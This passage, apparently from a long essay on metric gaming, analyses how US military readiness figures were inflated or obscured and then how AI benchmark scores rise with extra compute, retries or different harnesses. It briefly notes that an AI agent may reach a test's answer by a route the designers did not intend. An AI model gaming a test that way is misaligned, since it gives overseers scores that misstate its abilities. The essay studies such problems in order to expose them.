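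To find out whether the longer interval saves work, the Air Force would need to know how much larger the later overhauls are. If, for example, an overhaul takes 40,000 hours when tankers arrive every five years, the average is 8,000 hours a year. With a six-year interval, the average would be the same if an overhaul took 48,000 hours. The longer interval therefore saves work only if the extra year adds less than 20 percent to the hours for an overhaul, including any additional repairs that bases have to make in the meantime.

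The depot could measure this by recording the corrosion, cracks and repair hours it finds on each tanker. It would have to compare aircraft of similar age that had flown similar hours in similar climates, since a tanker parked by the sea may corrode faster than one kept in a dry place. The fairest test would be to choose at random which tankers wait the extra year. If the Air Force extended the interval only for tankers in the best condition, it would learn little about how the delay affects the others.

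Average repair hours wouldn't establish safety on their own, because one dangerous crack can matter more than a hundred routine repairs. Engineers would also need to inspect the places where cracks are most likely during the sixth year, and the Air Force would need a rule for returning to five years if damage was growing too quickly.

The evidence is mixed. Officials at several bases told GAO that corrosion was prematurely damaging both the old KC-135 and the new KC-46A. Officials at a New Jersey base said depot workers had found corrosion on the engine mounts of every KC-46A they had taken apart. Leaving such damage for an extra year could make it much more expensive to repair.

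On the other hand, depot visits can introduce faults. Units reported badly routed cables and foreign objects left in aircraft after overhauls, and one described an emergency landing caused partly by a depot error. Fewer visits would mean fewer opportunities for such mistakes. GAO found that the Air Force hadn't comprehensively assessed the risks of sustaining its tankers, so it is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

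### Borrowed aircraft

Officials at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma told GAO that bases borrow tankers from one another to meet their missions, a practice they called "regionalization".

Lending tankers between bases can put them to better use, though it doesn't increase the number that can fly. If one base needs eight tankers and has six, while another needs eight and has ten, lending two gives both bases what they need. But if the second base needs all ten and has to cancel training flights, the lost training is a displaced cost.

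An auditor could tell these cases apart by looking at the flights the lender cancelled while its tankers were away. It would also help to know what condition the tankers came back in, because a borrower has less reason than an owner to fix a small leak.

### Ships, submarines and buildings

The Navy has often kept surface ships in service with maintenance left undone. GAO's *Navy Ships* (2022) reports that the Navy estimated its backlog of deferred depot maintenance at nearly $1.8 billion, with nearly $1.7 billion for surface ships and the rest for aircraft carriers. Navy officials said the backlog had contributed to decisions to retire nine ships early, at a loss of 34 years of service.

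Until GAO asked for that estimate, the Navy's accounts showed a much smaller problem. Its 2021 financial report listed only about $181 million of unfunded deferred ship maintenance, roughly a tenth of the backlog. The Navy has since included backlog information in its budget requests, but in July 2026 it was still working on the figures for its annual financial report and hoped to revise them in the November 2027 edition.

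About $1.2 billion of the backlog was for ships that the Navy had proposed to retire early. Skipping work on these ships can save money, but only if they retire on schedule. gCaptain's *GAO Sounds Alarm on Navy's Amphibious Fleet Readiness* reports that the Navy cancelled maintenance on some amphibious ships, which carry Marines and their equipment, because it planned to retire them, but then kept them in service while it waited for replacements. By March 2024, half of its 32 amphibious ships were in poor condition, and the Navy estimated that extending the life of older ones could cost up to $1 billion each.

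The Navy doesn't allow attack submarines to keep operating with overdue maintenance. A submarine that is no longer certified for normal operations has to stay at the pier until a shipyard can take it. The Navy pays the crew during the wait and still has to pay for the repairs.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) calculates that attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days between fiscal 2016 and 2025 because they were waiting for a shipyard or their overhauls ran late. Crewing and supporting active submarines during those days cost an estimated $3.4 billion. Public shipyards completed only about 11 percent of attack submarine overhauls on time. These figures measure the effects of delay, not the amount of unfinished repair work, so they shouldn't be added to the surface ships' backlog.

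The Navy cut the idle time of submarines due to return to sea from 1,518 days in fiscal 2022 to 166 in fiscal 2025. But the wait for submarines due to leave service has grown over a longer period, reaching 1,260 days in fiscal 2025. The USS Pasadena, for example, has been waiting for a dry dock since January 2025 and will probably wait until November 2028, at a cost of over $300 million.

Someone who saw only the figures for returning submarines might think the Navy had almost solved the problem. But the change wasn't necessarily meant to mislead. Giving scarce dry docks to submarines that will sail again is reasonable, and GAO attributes most of the expected growth in the other queue to old submarines reaching the end of their lives and to earthquake-related limits at one shipyard.

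Sailors also do some maintenance themselves, and the total backlog of this work can fall while more serious repairs accumulate. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, told a Senate subcommittee that the overall backlog had declined for surface ships and aircraft carriers but increased for submarines. Yet the backlog of repairs that could limit a ship's missions grew by about 8 percent in fiscal 2023. A crew can shorten its list by clearing a hundred small jobs while an important radar repair waits, which may leave the ship less capable.

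The backlog for military buildings and runways is far larger. GAO reported in 2026 that it had reached $285 billion and that funding had fallen short of the Pentagon's goal of paying for 90 percent of estimated maintenance needs. If the estimate is right, even meeting that goal would leave a tenth of the work undone each year. The backlog would then grow further as undone repairs caused new damage, such as when a leaking roof rots the beams beneath it.

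Aircraft readiness rates don't measure the condition of the buildings where mechanics sleep. Maurer described barracks with mould, broken fire alarms and extreme temperatures. When a base postpones those repairs to pay for something else, the people who live there bear part of the burden.

### Flying less and training later

General David Goldfein, who led the US Air Force until 2020, remarked that the quickest way to raise the mission capable rate is to stop flying. Suppose a squadron makes 100 flights a month and finds a new fault after one flight in 20, which gives it about five faults a month to repair. If it makes only 40 flights, it has about two, and its mechanics can catch up on older repairs. The mission capable rate rises, but the pilots get less than half as much practice.

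A short pause can be sensible, especially if mechanics use it to fix a recurring fault. But lost practice is also a deferred cost. A pilot who hasn't refuelled in the air for months may need several supervised flights before doing it on a mission, and those flights use instructors and aircraft that other pilots need.

Training can suffer from too many operations as well as from too little flying. In 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. GAO told Congress that September that 37 percent of warfare certifications for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June, more than five times the share it had reported in 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier.

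A certification records that a crew has shown it can do a particular kind of work. The ships in Japan had no scheduled time set aside for training, so the Navy got more operating days from them, but their crews fell behind on renewing certifications. A commander who counted only ships at sea would have seen a busy, available fleet.

The expired certifications don't prove that missed training caused either collision, since a crew can remain competent after its certificate expires. But they did give the Navy a record of the training it had postponed, whereas a developer who copies a block of code without telling anyone leaves none. The Navy kept sending the ships out despite that record.

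Crews can postpone sleep too. Maurer reported that Navy investigators cited fatigue as a key factor in a 2025 collision between the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and a merchant ship. Crew members described a "just get it done" atmosphere.

### The services' case for swaps and delays

The best evidence for cannibalization comes from a 1987 US Army experiment with similar helicopter units. Readiness rates fell by more than 25 percent when the Army made units stop cannibalizing, and returned to their earlier levels when cannibalization resumed. An Army study in 2000 cited this result and concluded that cannibalization was a useful tool for commanders, although maintenance officers who took part in the study said it caused as many problems as it solved.

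The experiment shows that swaps can keep many more helicopters flying when the supply of parts doesn't change. It doesn't show whether the gain was worth the additional work, because readiness rates don't include that work. It also doesn't show what would happen if the Army stopped cannibalizing and spent the time saved on improving supply. The Army didn't repeat the experiment, and the 1987 result may not apply to other aircraft.

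The Pentagon also argued that the costs were small, telling GAO in 2001 that cannibalization accounted for a "negligible percentage" of total maintenance hours and that the number of cases was declining. GAO answered that 5.3 million hours was a significant amount of work, particularly as the counts were incomplete. Both could be right, because a small share of maintenance hours across the services can hide a heavy burden on the mechanics of one bomber fleet.

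When the only manufacturer can't deliver a part for months, a squadron may have no better choice than to take one from an aircraft that already can't fly. Leaving a working cable in a grounded fighter doesn't speed up delivery of the missing ones. The Navy might have avoided the problem by buying the rights to the design years earlier, but the mechanics couldn't make that decision.

Delaying an overhaul can be sensible for the same reason. If every dry dock is full, a ship taken out of service on the planned date may only sit waiting for one. GAO estimates that each idle day costs about $220,000 for a Los Angeles-class submarine. If a surface ship keeps sailing until a dock is free, the Navy gets some use from the crew it is already paying. But the case for delay depends on the ship being safe to sail and on the Navy keeping a place for it when the dock becomes available.

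Units can also make cannibalization less harmful. At bases in Virginia and Alaska, the Air Force consolidated the work, and squadrons took turns providing a donor aircraft and mechanics. According to GAO, this reduced the number of cannibalized aircraft and the time they stayed that way. Squadrons could still share scarce parts, but a single aircraft was less likely to lose hundreds of them.

The case for cannibalization is much weaker when the part is already on the base. If the Navy study group's upper estimate was right, half of the Navy's cannibalizations happened because taking a part from another aircraft was quicker than waiting for a delivery. A squadron about to launch a rescue may need to save those few hours, but on a routine day someone could have driven the part over and spared the mechanics the extra work.

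## Changing what is counted: denominators, dates and definitions

Swapping parts and postponing overhauls affect the aircraft themselves. A readiness figure can also improve because someone changes which aircraft it covers, which deadline applies, or what an aircraft must be able to do to count as ready. The bus company's clerk did something similar by deleting cancelled departures from the schedule. The military cases are harder to judge because the people who made the changes usually had a sensible reason.

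### An order to reach 80 percent in a year

In September 2018, US Secretary of Defense James Mattis ordered the armed services to raise the mission capable rates of their F-16, F-22, F-35 and F/A-18 fleets to at least 80 percent by the end of fiscal 2019, a year later. The Navy's rate for its Super Hornets was about 50 percent at the time.

Six days before the deadline, the U.S. Navy's *Naval Aviation Achieves SECDEF Readiness Target, Shifts Focus to Readiness Sustainment* (2019) announced that the Navy had met the target. It reported 343 mission capable Super Hornets, which it said was more than 80 percent.

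The War Zone's *Navy Super Hornets Hit Big 80 Percent Readiness Goal* (2019) points out that the 343 jets counted as ready were only 63 percent of the 546 Super Hornets the Navy reportedly had.

### Eighty percent of which aircraft?

The Navy had divided by a smaller number of aircraft. It told The War Zone that the rate applied only to "operational" aircraft, those assigned to the squadrons that fly from its carriers. The Navy's goal was 341 mission capable aircraft, which is 80 percent of 426, so it probably left out about 120. Many of these were presumably in training and test squadrons.

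This is a reasonable choice for an admiral who wants to know how many jets could go to war on the carriers, since test jets wouldn't normally go with them. But carrier squadrons also need new pilots, who learn to fly in the training squadrons. If the Navy gave scarce parts to the carrier squadrons first, the operational rate would rise while student pilots waited for aircraft. Nobody could tell from the announcement whether this had happened.

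The 63 percent figure is the lowest the rate for the whole fleet could have been that day. If the 343 aircraft were all in carrier squadrons, some of the other 120 were probably mission capable too. If half of them were, the rate would have been about 74 percent. To reach 80 percent of the whole fleet, the Navy would have needed 437 mission capable aircraft, 94 more than the 343.

The denominator also affects how large the improvement looks. The Navy said it had kept between 250 and 260 F/A-18s mission capable for a decade before the order.

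| Mission capable Super Hornets | Share of about 426 operational aircraft | Share of 546 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 260, the earlier level | 59 to 61 percent | 46 to 48 percent |
| 320, the level the Navy said it was sustaining | 75 percent | 59 percent |
| 343, the September peak | 81 percent | 63 percent |

The starting figure of about 50 percent fits the whole fleet better than the operational squadrons. The apparent rise from 50 to 80 percent may therefore combine a starting rate for all Super Hornets with a later rate for only some of them. With the same denominator throughout, the rise to the September peak is roughly 15 to 22 percentage points, which is still a large gain, provided the Navy counted mission capable aircraft the same way in both periods.

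Other fleets had similar complications. Guidance on the order applied the F-35 target only to aircraft from the sixth production batch onwards, which had a slightly higher rate than the whole F-35 fleet. An Air Force general said in September 2019 that active-duty F-16s had passed 80 percent but that Air Force Reserve and Air National Guard F-16s had not. F-16 officials acknowledged the following February that the aircraft had missed the target.

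### One good day or a good year

The Navy announced that it was sustaining more than 320 mission capable Super Hornets and had "surged" to 341 that month. On the operational count, the sustained level was about 75 percent. Like the English hospitals that hired extra staff for the measured week, the Navy reached its target through a temporary effort, although it said so openly.

In November 2020 GAO reported that none of the aircraft types under the order had averaged 80 percent across every day of fiscal 2019. It also found that the Super Hornet's rate generally improved during the year and reached 80 percent at particular times.

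These findings are consistent with the Navy's announcement. Mattis had asked for 80 percent by the end of the year, and a fleet that climbed steadily from 50 to 80 percent would average 65. The average shows that commanders had fewer usable aircraft during the year than the September figure suggests, but not whether the improvement would last.

The average for fiscal 2020 would have been a much better test of that, but the Pentagon dropped the target. General Charles Brown, then nominated to lead the Air Force, told the Senate in May 2020 that the 80 percent goal wasn't a requirement for that year. A Pentagon official told GAO that the department wanted a broader view of readiness than a goal for a few selected aircraft could give, which may have been a good reason.

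The Navy also measured the same rate in two ways. One system recorded whether each aircraft was mission capable at a single point each day, and the other recorded the share of total time it was mission capable. If a jet breaks down after the morning count and mechanics repair it overnight, the daily count misses the breakdown, while the other system includes the hours the jet couldn't fly.

The daily count gave a higher fiscal 2019 rate than the share of time for all 19 Navy and Marine Corps aircraft types that GAO examined. Three types met their service's own goals on the daily count, but only one did on the share of time. The Navy used the daily count to track progress towards Mattis's target because officials thought it better showed what the fleet could do if it had to "fight tonight", though they acknowledged that the other system gave a fuller picture of the aircraft's condition. GAO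 didn't say which was better, since each had advantages.

The Navy also set a separate goal for the Super Hornet. Capaccio and Tiron's *U.S. Military Fighter Jets Miss Readiness Goals, Watchdog Finds* reported that the aircraft missed this goal every year from fiscal 2011 to 2019. A fleet could therefore meet a well-publicised target in September and still miss its ordinary annual goal.

### Parts the Navy couldn't get

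Two months after the announcement, the Pentagon's Inspector General published an audit of Super Hornet spare parts. *Audit of Navy and Defense Logistics Agency Spare Parts* (2019) examined five of 20 parts on a Navy list of critical shortages. For all five, officials knew how many they needed but couldn't get enough.

The reasons varied. The cockpit display used a type of glass that nobody made any more, and in December 2018 the repair contractor had only 68 pieces left. The only company that could make a communication antenna had moved to another state and had trouble restarting production, so the supply agency went 13 months without a contract for it. Rudder repairs were late because only one or two of a Navy workshop's three test benches worked at any given time.

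Mechanics made up for shortages by taking parts from other Super Hornets. From October 2016 to December 2018, they did this about 10 times per 100 flights on the single-seat model and 12 times on the two-seat model. The auditors warned that the shortages and swaps might prevent the Navy from reaching 80 percent.

The audit is weaker evidence against the September announcement than its publication date suggests. Its cannibalization figures ended nine months before the Navy announced success, so they can't show whether mechanics swapped more parts during the surge. The auditors also chose the five parts because they had the highest demand and the longest waits, so other parts may have been much easier to get. Still, the audit shows that some serious supply problems persisted in the year the Navy was trying to reach the target.

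The auditors also found that a rule about how long an aircraft had gone without flying could encourage swaps. Squadron officials said they needed a wing commander's approval to take a part from an aircraft that hadn't flown for more than 30 days, and approval from the commander of Naval Air Forces after 90 days. They said they moved parts before aircraft reached these limits to avoid the longer approval process.

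In the auditors' example, a squadron might move a part to an aircraft that had been grounded for 80 days, then use that aircraft for a training flight even though another was available. A squadron that keeps rotating parts like this will have fewer aircraft grounded for over 90 days without getting any more parts. The Navy agreed to check how five randomly chosen squadrons were following the rules.

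The audit also contains a possible explanation for a real improvement. From fiscal 2013 to 2016, the office that manages the Super Hornet received much less money for spare parts than it requested. In fiscal 2017 it received $195.3 million, about $64 million more than it had requested. Navy officials said such increases take time to have an effect, so some of the aircraft that returned to service in 2019 may have done so because the Navy was buying parts it had gone without.

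### The Navy's case for real improvement

The Navy's explanation is that it learned to repair aircraft faster. Admiral Jim Kilby, then acting head of the service, told a 2025 panel that an inspection that used to take 14 days now took three, according to a transcript on the Navy's website. He also said that maintenance turnaround time had fallen by 59 percent and that the Navy had kept 341 aircraft ready for six years.

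Shorter inspections alone probably explain only a small part of the increase. If each of 426 aircraft had one such inspection a year, making each inspection 11 days shorter would put about 13 more aircraft in service on an average day. The Navy needed more than 80 additional aircraft to get from its earlier level to 341. The estimated gain would be larger if aircraft were inspected more than once a year.

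The 11 days were a real saving if the mechanics prepared tools and parts in advance and still made every check, but if they left out checks, some faults might appear later. Vice Admiral Carl Chebi told the same panel that naval aviation's safety record was stagnant but not getting worse. That is slightly reassuring, but the record covers every type of naval aircraft, so a problem with Super Hornets could be too small to show up in it.

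Faster repairs could explain more. Suppose a jet flies for 20 days between faults and each repair takes 10 days, so it is available 67 percent of the time. If repairs take 59 percent less time, or about four days, it is available 83 percent of the time. But taking a part from another aircraft can also make a repair look faster, because the mechanic finishes the first jet sooner and leaves the donor aircraft waiting. To rule this out, the Navy would also have to publish how long donor aircraft waited.

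A squadron can also improve its mission capable rate by flying less. An admiral's statement in 2019 that naval aviation had used its full allocation of flight hours for the first time in some time is evidence against that explanation. But The War Zone reported that a funding shortage that summer had reduced flying by some Atlantic units with patrol aircraft, transport aircraft and helicopters. It couldn't establish whether these cuts had helped the Super Hornets. If the Navy had moved money from those units to its fighters, some of the improvement would have come at their expense.

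The claim to have kept 341 aircraft ready for six years would be the best evidence if outsiders could verify it. A squadron can work overtime and put off repairs for a month, but it would struggle to keep that up for six years. The Inspector General reported that Super Hornets were due for planned depot maintenance every six years, so most of the fleet should have been through a depot since 2019. That work would probably have revealed any neglected corrosion or damage.

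However, the six-year figure comes from the Navy, and Kilby didn't say whether 341 was an average, a minimum or a level the fleet reached repeatedly. Another admiral on the panel said that keeping the number there took "an all-hands effort all the time". Readiness may really have improved, even if it remained hard to sustain. In 2025, GAO found that maintainers were still taking cables from grounded Super Hornets.

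### Deadlines that move after the work is finished

Before an aircraft arrives at a depot, the Air Force estimates how many days the planned work will take and uses that estimate to set a target date. When mechanics open up the aircraft, they may find unexpected corrosion or cracks. The depot can then ask for more time, which produces a revised target date. Air Force rules allow these requests up to 15 days after the work is finished.

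GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) measured delays at the Air Force's three depots against both the original and revised dates. In fiscal 2024, 73 percent of aircraft were late against the original date, up from 31 percent in fiscal 2019. Only 34 percent were late against the revised date, which the Air Force mainly used to report its performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*.

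Revising a target date can make the measure of delay fairer. Suppose a depot plans a 100-day overhaul, but mechanics find a crack that takes 30 days to repair and a staff shortage adds another 10, so the work takes 140 days. If the depot moves the target to 130 days, the aircraft is recorded as 10 days late, which is the delay the depot caused. If the depot instead waits until the aircraft leaves and moves the target to 140 days, the aircraft is recorded as on time, and the record no longer shows the delay from the staff shortage.

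GAO found that depots often changed an aircraft's due date to match exactly how long the work had taken. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, they did this for 49 percent of the aircraft that missed their original due dates. The share was 25 percent at the Ogden depot in Utah, 34 percent at Warner Robins in Georgia and 89 percent at Oklahoma City.

In fiscal 2024 the Oklahoma City depot finished 85 aircraft later than their original target dates. It then revised the target for every one of them to match the actual duration, so it reported no late aircraft that year. Unplanned work may explain the whole delay for some aircraft, but all 85 revisions would be justified only if the depot's own staffing, equipment and management had added no days to any of the delays, which is hard to believe.

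In another case, the Warner Robins depot expected to spend 151 days on an F-15 fighter. Unplanned work kept the aircraft there for three years, but the depot didn't count it as delayed. The Air Force's rules allowed this, so the record wasn't fabricated, but a squadron waiting for its aircraft would have learned very little from it.

Revising dates also made it hard to see whether depots were improving. Depots revised dates for an average of 39 percent of aircraft from fiscal 2020 to 2023, then for 61 percent in fiscal 2024. Officials said that earlier leaders had asked for fewer revisions to show how much trouble old aircraft, missing parts and staff shortages were causing. In fiscal 2024, performance improved against the revised dates but continued to worsen against the original ones.

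Moving a date can also leave a delay unexplained. The Air Force required a cause to be entered in its tracking system only when an aircraft missed its revised date. If the depot changed the date to match the actual duration, nobody had to enter a cause. The system also had no category for unplanned work, which Air Force officials considered a major cause of delays.

Even if the Air Force measures delays against the original date, the percentage of late aircraft doesn't show how serious those delays were. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, 46 percent of KC-46 tankers were late, typically by about eight days. Among C-5 transport aircraft, 83 percent were late, with a median delay of 376 days. The percentages alone make the two fleets' delays look more alike than they were.

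Air Force officials said they used revised dates because they didn't want to penalise depots for unplanned work, which is outside their control. This is a fair objection to judging a depot manager by the original date alone. If managers were blamed for delays caused by hidden cracks, they might avoid taking the oldest aircraft or discourage mechanics from inspecting them thoroughly.

GAO answered that the Air Force could report the whole delay and separately report how much of it was outside the depot's control. In the example above, the aircraft would be reported as 40 days late, with 30 of those days due to unplanned work. The squadron would know how long it had been without the aircraft, and the depot manager would be held responsible for only 10 days.

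The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to make the original date a primary measure, report the share of delay outside the depots' control and limit revisions after work is finished. It partly agreed with two others about adding unplanned work and all late aircraft to the existing system for tracking the causes of delay. The Air Force accepted that it should record this information but wanted to find another place to do so.

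Separating these causes will require some judgement. If mechanics find the same corrosion on nearly every aircraft of one type, planners should have expected the work, even though it may be unplanned. They could add time for it to the original estimate for the next aircraft, although any fixed date also gives them a reason to add more time than they need.

### Adjusted results and the F-35 fees

The F-35 programme made a similar allowance for work outside a contractor's control, but its adjusted figures affected how much the contractor earned. Military Times reported that from 2020 to 2023 the Pentagon's programme office paid Lockheed Martin more than $114 million of about $269 million available in incentive fees, which were meant to improve full mission capable rates and the supply of parts. GAO estimated that upward adjustments in 19 of 39 payment periods roughly doubled what Lockheed earned.

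Small adjustments can have large effects when fees depend on thresholds. Suppose a contractor gets $1 million if the rate is 40 percent or higher and nothing if it is lower. If the raw rate is 38 percent and both sides agree that the military's own delays lowered it by 3 points, they adjust it to 41 percent and the contractor gets $1 million. If they agree on 1 point instead, the adjusted rate is 39 percent and the contractor gets nothing, yet it is hard to prove that the delays lowered the rate by 3 points rather than 1.

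An allowance for military delays that lower the rate through no fault of Lockheed should also account for extra work by military mechanics that can raise it. For example, mechanics might swap parts between aircraft because Lockheed delivered spares late. If the adjustment corrected only for the delays, Lockheed would still get credit for the mechanics' work.

The programme office also set thresholds that didn't match what the services needed. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* concluded that this was one reason the incentives didn't achieve the programme's readiness goals. The fleet kept missing those goals, and its readiness declined. The adjustments weakened the link between Lockheed's pay and the number of aircraft ready to fight, though they didn't hide the decline from GAO.

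Poor records made the payments hard to check. During GAO's review, the programme office provided three different versions of its fee spreadsheet. It had also used a different formula from the one in the contract and had not documented the change. Officials said the contract's formula overstated Lockheed's performance. The new formula paid the company an estimated $3.7 million less, so not every undocumented change favoured the contractor.

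The current contract, for 2025 to 2028, has no incentive fees tied to full mission capable rates. It rewards the supply of parts instead, with targets that GAO found were below the programme's own goals. This avoids arguments about whose delays grounded an aircraft, but Lockheed could meet a supply target while many aircraft stayed on the ground. Kilby described a similar problem in the Navy, where supply staff had measured success by how many parts they shipped instead of how many aircraft were ready to fly.

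Paying a contractor regardless of readiness can be worse. In a separate audit, the DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed $1.7 billion without deducting anything for poor performance, even though F-35 readiness rates were below the services' minimum requirements. In fiscal 2024 the aircraft were unavailable to fly half the time, on average. The Inspector General recommended adding incentive metrics to the contract. The Pentagon could use such metrics and still allow for delays outside Lockheed's control, as long as it kept the raw readiness rate and recorded the reason for each adjustment.

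### Tankers that can't refuel

A definition can give a misleading result even if nobody changes it. For example, a tanker can count as mission capable even if it can't refuel another aircraft. Refuelling is the main reason the Air Force has tankers, so the count can overstate how many are able to do their main job. The definition is still useful for some purposes, such as evacuating wounded soldiers, because a tanker can carry patients even when its refuelling equipment is broken.

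The definition could also affect which repairs seem most valuable. Suppose a base has two tankers with broken refuelling equipment. One can still fly, while the other also has a broken engine. Repairing the engine adds one mission capable tanker, but neither tanker can refuel other aircraft. Repairing the refuelling equipment on the tanker that flies lets it refuel other aircraft, but doesn't change the base's mission capable rate.

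The full mission capable rate doesn't solve this problem because it can be too strict. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Air Force officials told GAO that this measure leaves out some tankers that can refuel other aircraft but can't do another of their missions. Such a tanker might be unable to carry patients, for example.

The number of tankers that can refuel other aircraft therefore lies between the two counts. In March 2026 the Air Force had 476 tankers. If 70 percent were mission capable and 40 percent were fully mission capable, between about 190 and 333 could refuel, which is too wide a range for a planner to schedule an air campaign.

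Those percentages are only an example, because the real rates are secret. Aviation Week reports that the Air Force has stopped publishing mission capable rates for its aircraft after doing so for many years. It has a good military reason not to tell an enemy how many tankers work, but it can still make sure that its own commanders have a rate that measures refuelling.

GAO recommended that the Air Force set standards specifically for refuelling. Those standards would also make it easier to judge repairs to the KC-46. The day before GAO published its report, the Air Force secretary told a Senate subcommittee that the service believed it had fixed the camera system that KC-46 crews use to guide the refuelling boom. If the fault had kept some tankers from refuelling, the repair would increase the number that could, but the mission capable rate might not change, because those tankers could already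 carry cargo.

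## Unreported resources and shortcuts: AI benchmark scores

The Navy and the Air Force depots improved some of their figures by changing what they counted. An AI benchmark score can rise even when the tasks, the counting rule and the model stay the same, because the tester can use more computation, allow several attempts, use a better harness or let a person help. The agent may also get the right answer by a route the test's designers didn't intend. Whether such a score is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support.

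### Paying for more computation

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the tester can choose how much reasoning they do. More reasoning uses more tokens and so costs more. Extra reasoning is a legitimate part of a system, because customers can pay for it too. But a score from an expensive run is misleading when someone uses it to claim that a model is better value, or that the technology has improved at a given price.

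To make such costs visible, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They recorded the cost of each of the 21,730 runs, which came to about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, they worked out which models gave the best accuracy for a given budget.

The most expensive model tested was among the best-value models on only one of the nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30 percent, while the smaller o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a model scored the same or worse at the higher reasoning setting. However, most of these comparisons used Anthropic models, for which the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so they provide little evidence about much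 larger budgets.

The harness also affected the cost of testing. On a benchmark of website tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses the leaderboard's records to examine which differences in accuracy were large enough to justify paying more. On 48 programming tasks, the best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. The evidence wasn't strong enough to show that the more expensive agent was better.

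That may seem surprising for such a large gap. The statistical test looks only at tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is like a coin toss. When there are m of them and the same agent wins them all, the probability of a result that one-sided is

p = 2 × (1/2)ᵐ

With five such tasks, p is about 6 percent, and with six it is about 3 percent. Researchers usually want p below 5 percent, so one agent must win at least six more tasks than the other. On 48 tasks, that is a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

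In practice, the weaker agent usually solves some tasks that the stronger one misses. If ten tasks were solved only by the expensive agent and three only by the cheap one, the gap would still be seven, but p would be about 9 percent. Srinivasan and Menzies also required stronger evidence because they were comparing many pairs of agents, some of which would differ by luck. They estimated that even without this stricter requirement, the true gap would have to be about 21 points for the benchmark to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

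The problem also appeared outside programming. Across seven benchmarks, researchers compared each best-value agent with the next more expensive best-value agent. In 27 of 35 comparisons, they couldn't establish that spending more improved accuracy.

The more expensive agent may still be the better choice. If the seven-task gap is real, that agent fixes seven more bugs for an extra $136.62, or about $20 each. Many companies would pay a developer more than that to fix a bug. If the gap is luck, the company is paying five times as much for no improvement. It is therefore sensible to test both agents on more tasks.

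Even when a leaderboard reports costs, they can be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the token records and found that most published figures were about right, but one run was listed at $489.29 instead of $41.76, apparently because the records counted some stored text twice. Other figures were based on old price lists, which made one model's runs look five times as expensive as they would at the newer prices.

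The reported cost figures exclude hosting, outside tools and the time people spend reviewing an agent's work. They also exclude later upkeep of the code, which can cost much more than the run.

Cost also depends on the choice of tasks. Agents spent an average of $4.38 per attempt on the hardest programming tasks, against $2.59 on those of medium difficulty. The researchers' estimate of the full benchmark's cost from medium tasks alone was about 20 percent too low. A company with many difficult bugs could therefore pay more than it expected and still leave most of them unfixed.

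### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

Prices also affect how fast AI appears to improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

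The cost of setting a new record can rise while the cost of matching an old one falls. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record needs 100 times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times as much as before. Matching last year's record may cost a fraction of what it did then.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They measured how quickly scores rose over time, then did so again with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. Holding cost constant roughly halved the rate of improvement among the best-value models on a set of difficult science questions. The effect was smaller for mathematics and programming.

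The result for science questions is an association, so it doesn't prove that spending caused half of the progress. The association also disappears among the models that set records, although there were only seven of them. The programming data are even more limited. The best estimate is that the price of a given score fell by a factor of nearly five a year, but the uncertainty range includes the possibility that it didn't fall.

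### Several attempts at the same task

A tester can also let a model try each task more than once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results on a benchmark in which models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 55.9 percent with one attempt to 68.7 percent with up to four.

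Sol's score rose from 55.9 percent with one attempt per task to 68.7 percent with four. If it had a 55.9 percent chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would have solved about 96 percent of tasks within four attempts. The gap suggests that it failed some tasks repeatedly.

Retries are a legitimate part of a system if the user can tell which attempt worked. A developer with good automated tests can run the agent again until the code passes. At Astra's success rates, this would take at most 1.36 attempts per task on average, because 88 percent of tasks need only one. A user who can't recognise a correct answer would have to pay for all four attempts and might still pick a wrong one.

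Agents aren't always good at choosing among their own attempts. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), describes a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents couldn't reliably identify which attempts had succeeded.

A score for "within four attempts" is misleading if someone uses it to claim that a user will get the right answer that often. OpenAI reported both this score and the single-attempt score, and used the single-attempt score in its main comparison table, so readers could see the difference.

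### How Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores an AI system partly by how many actions it takes compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that if a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and an AI system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a system can use a great deal of computation without directly lowering its score.

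ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's company designed. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning from earlier moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

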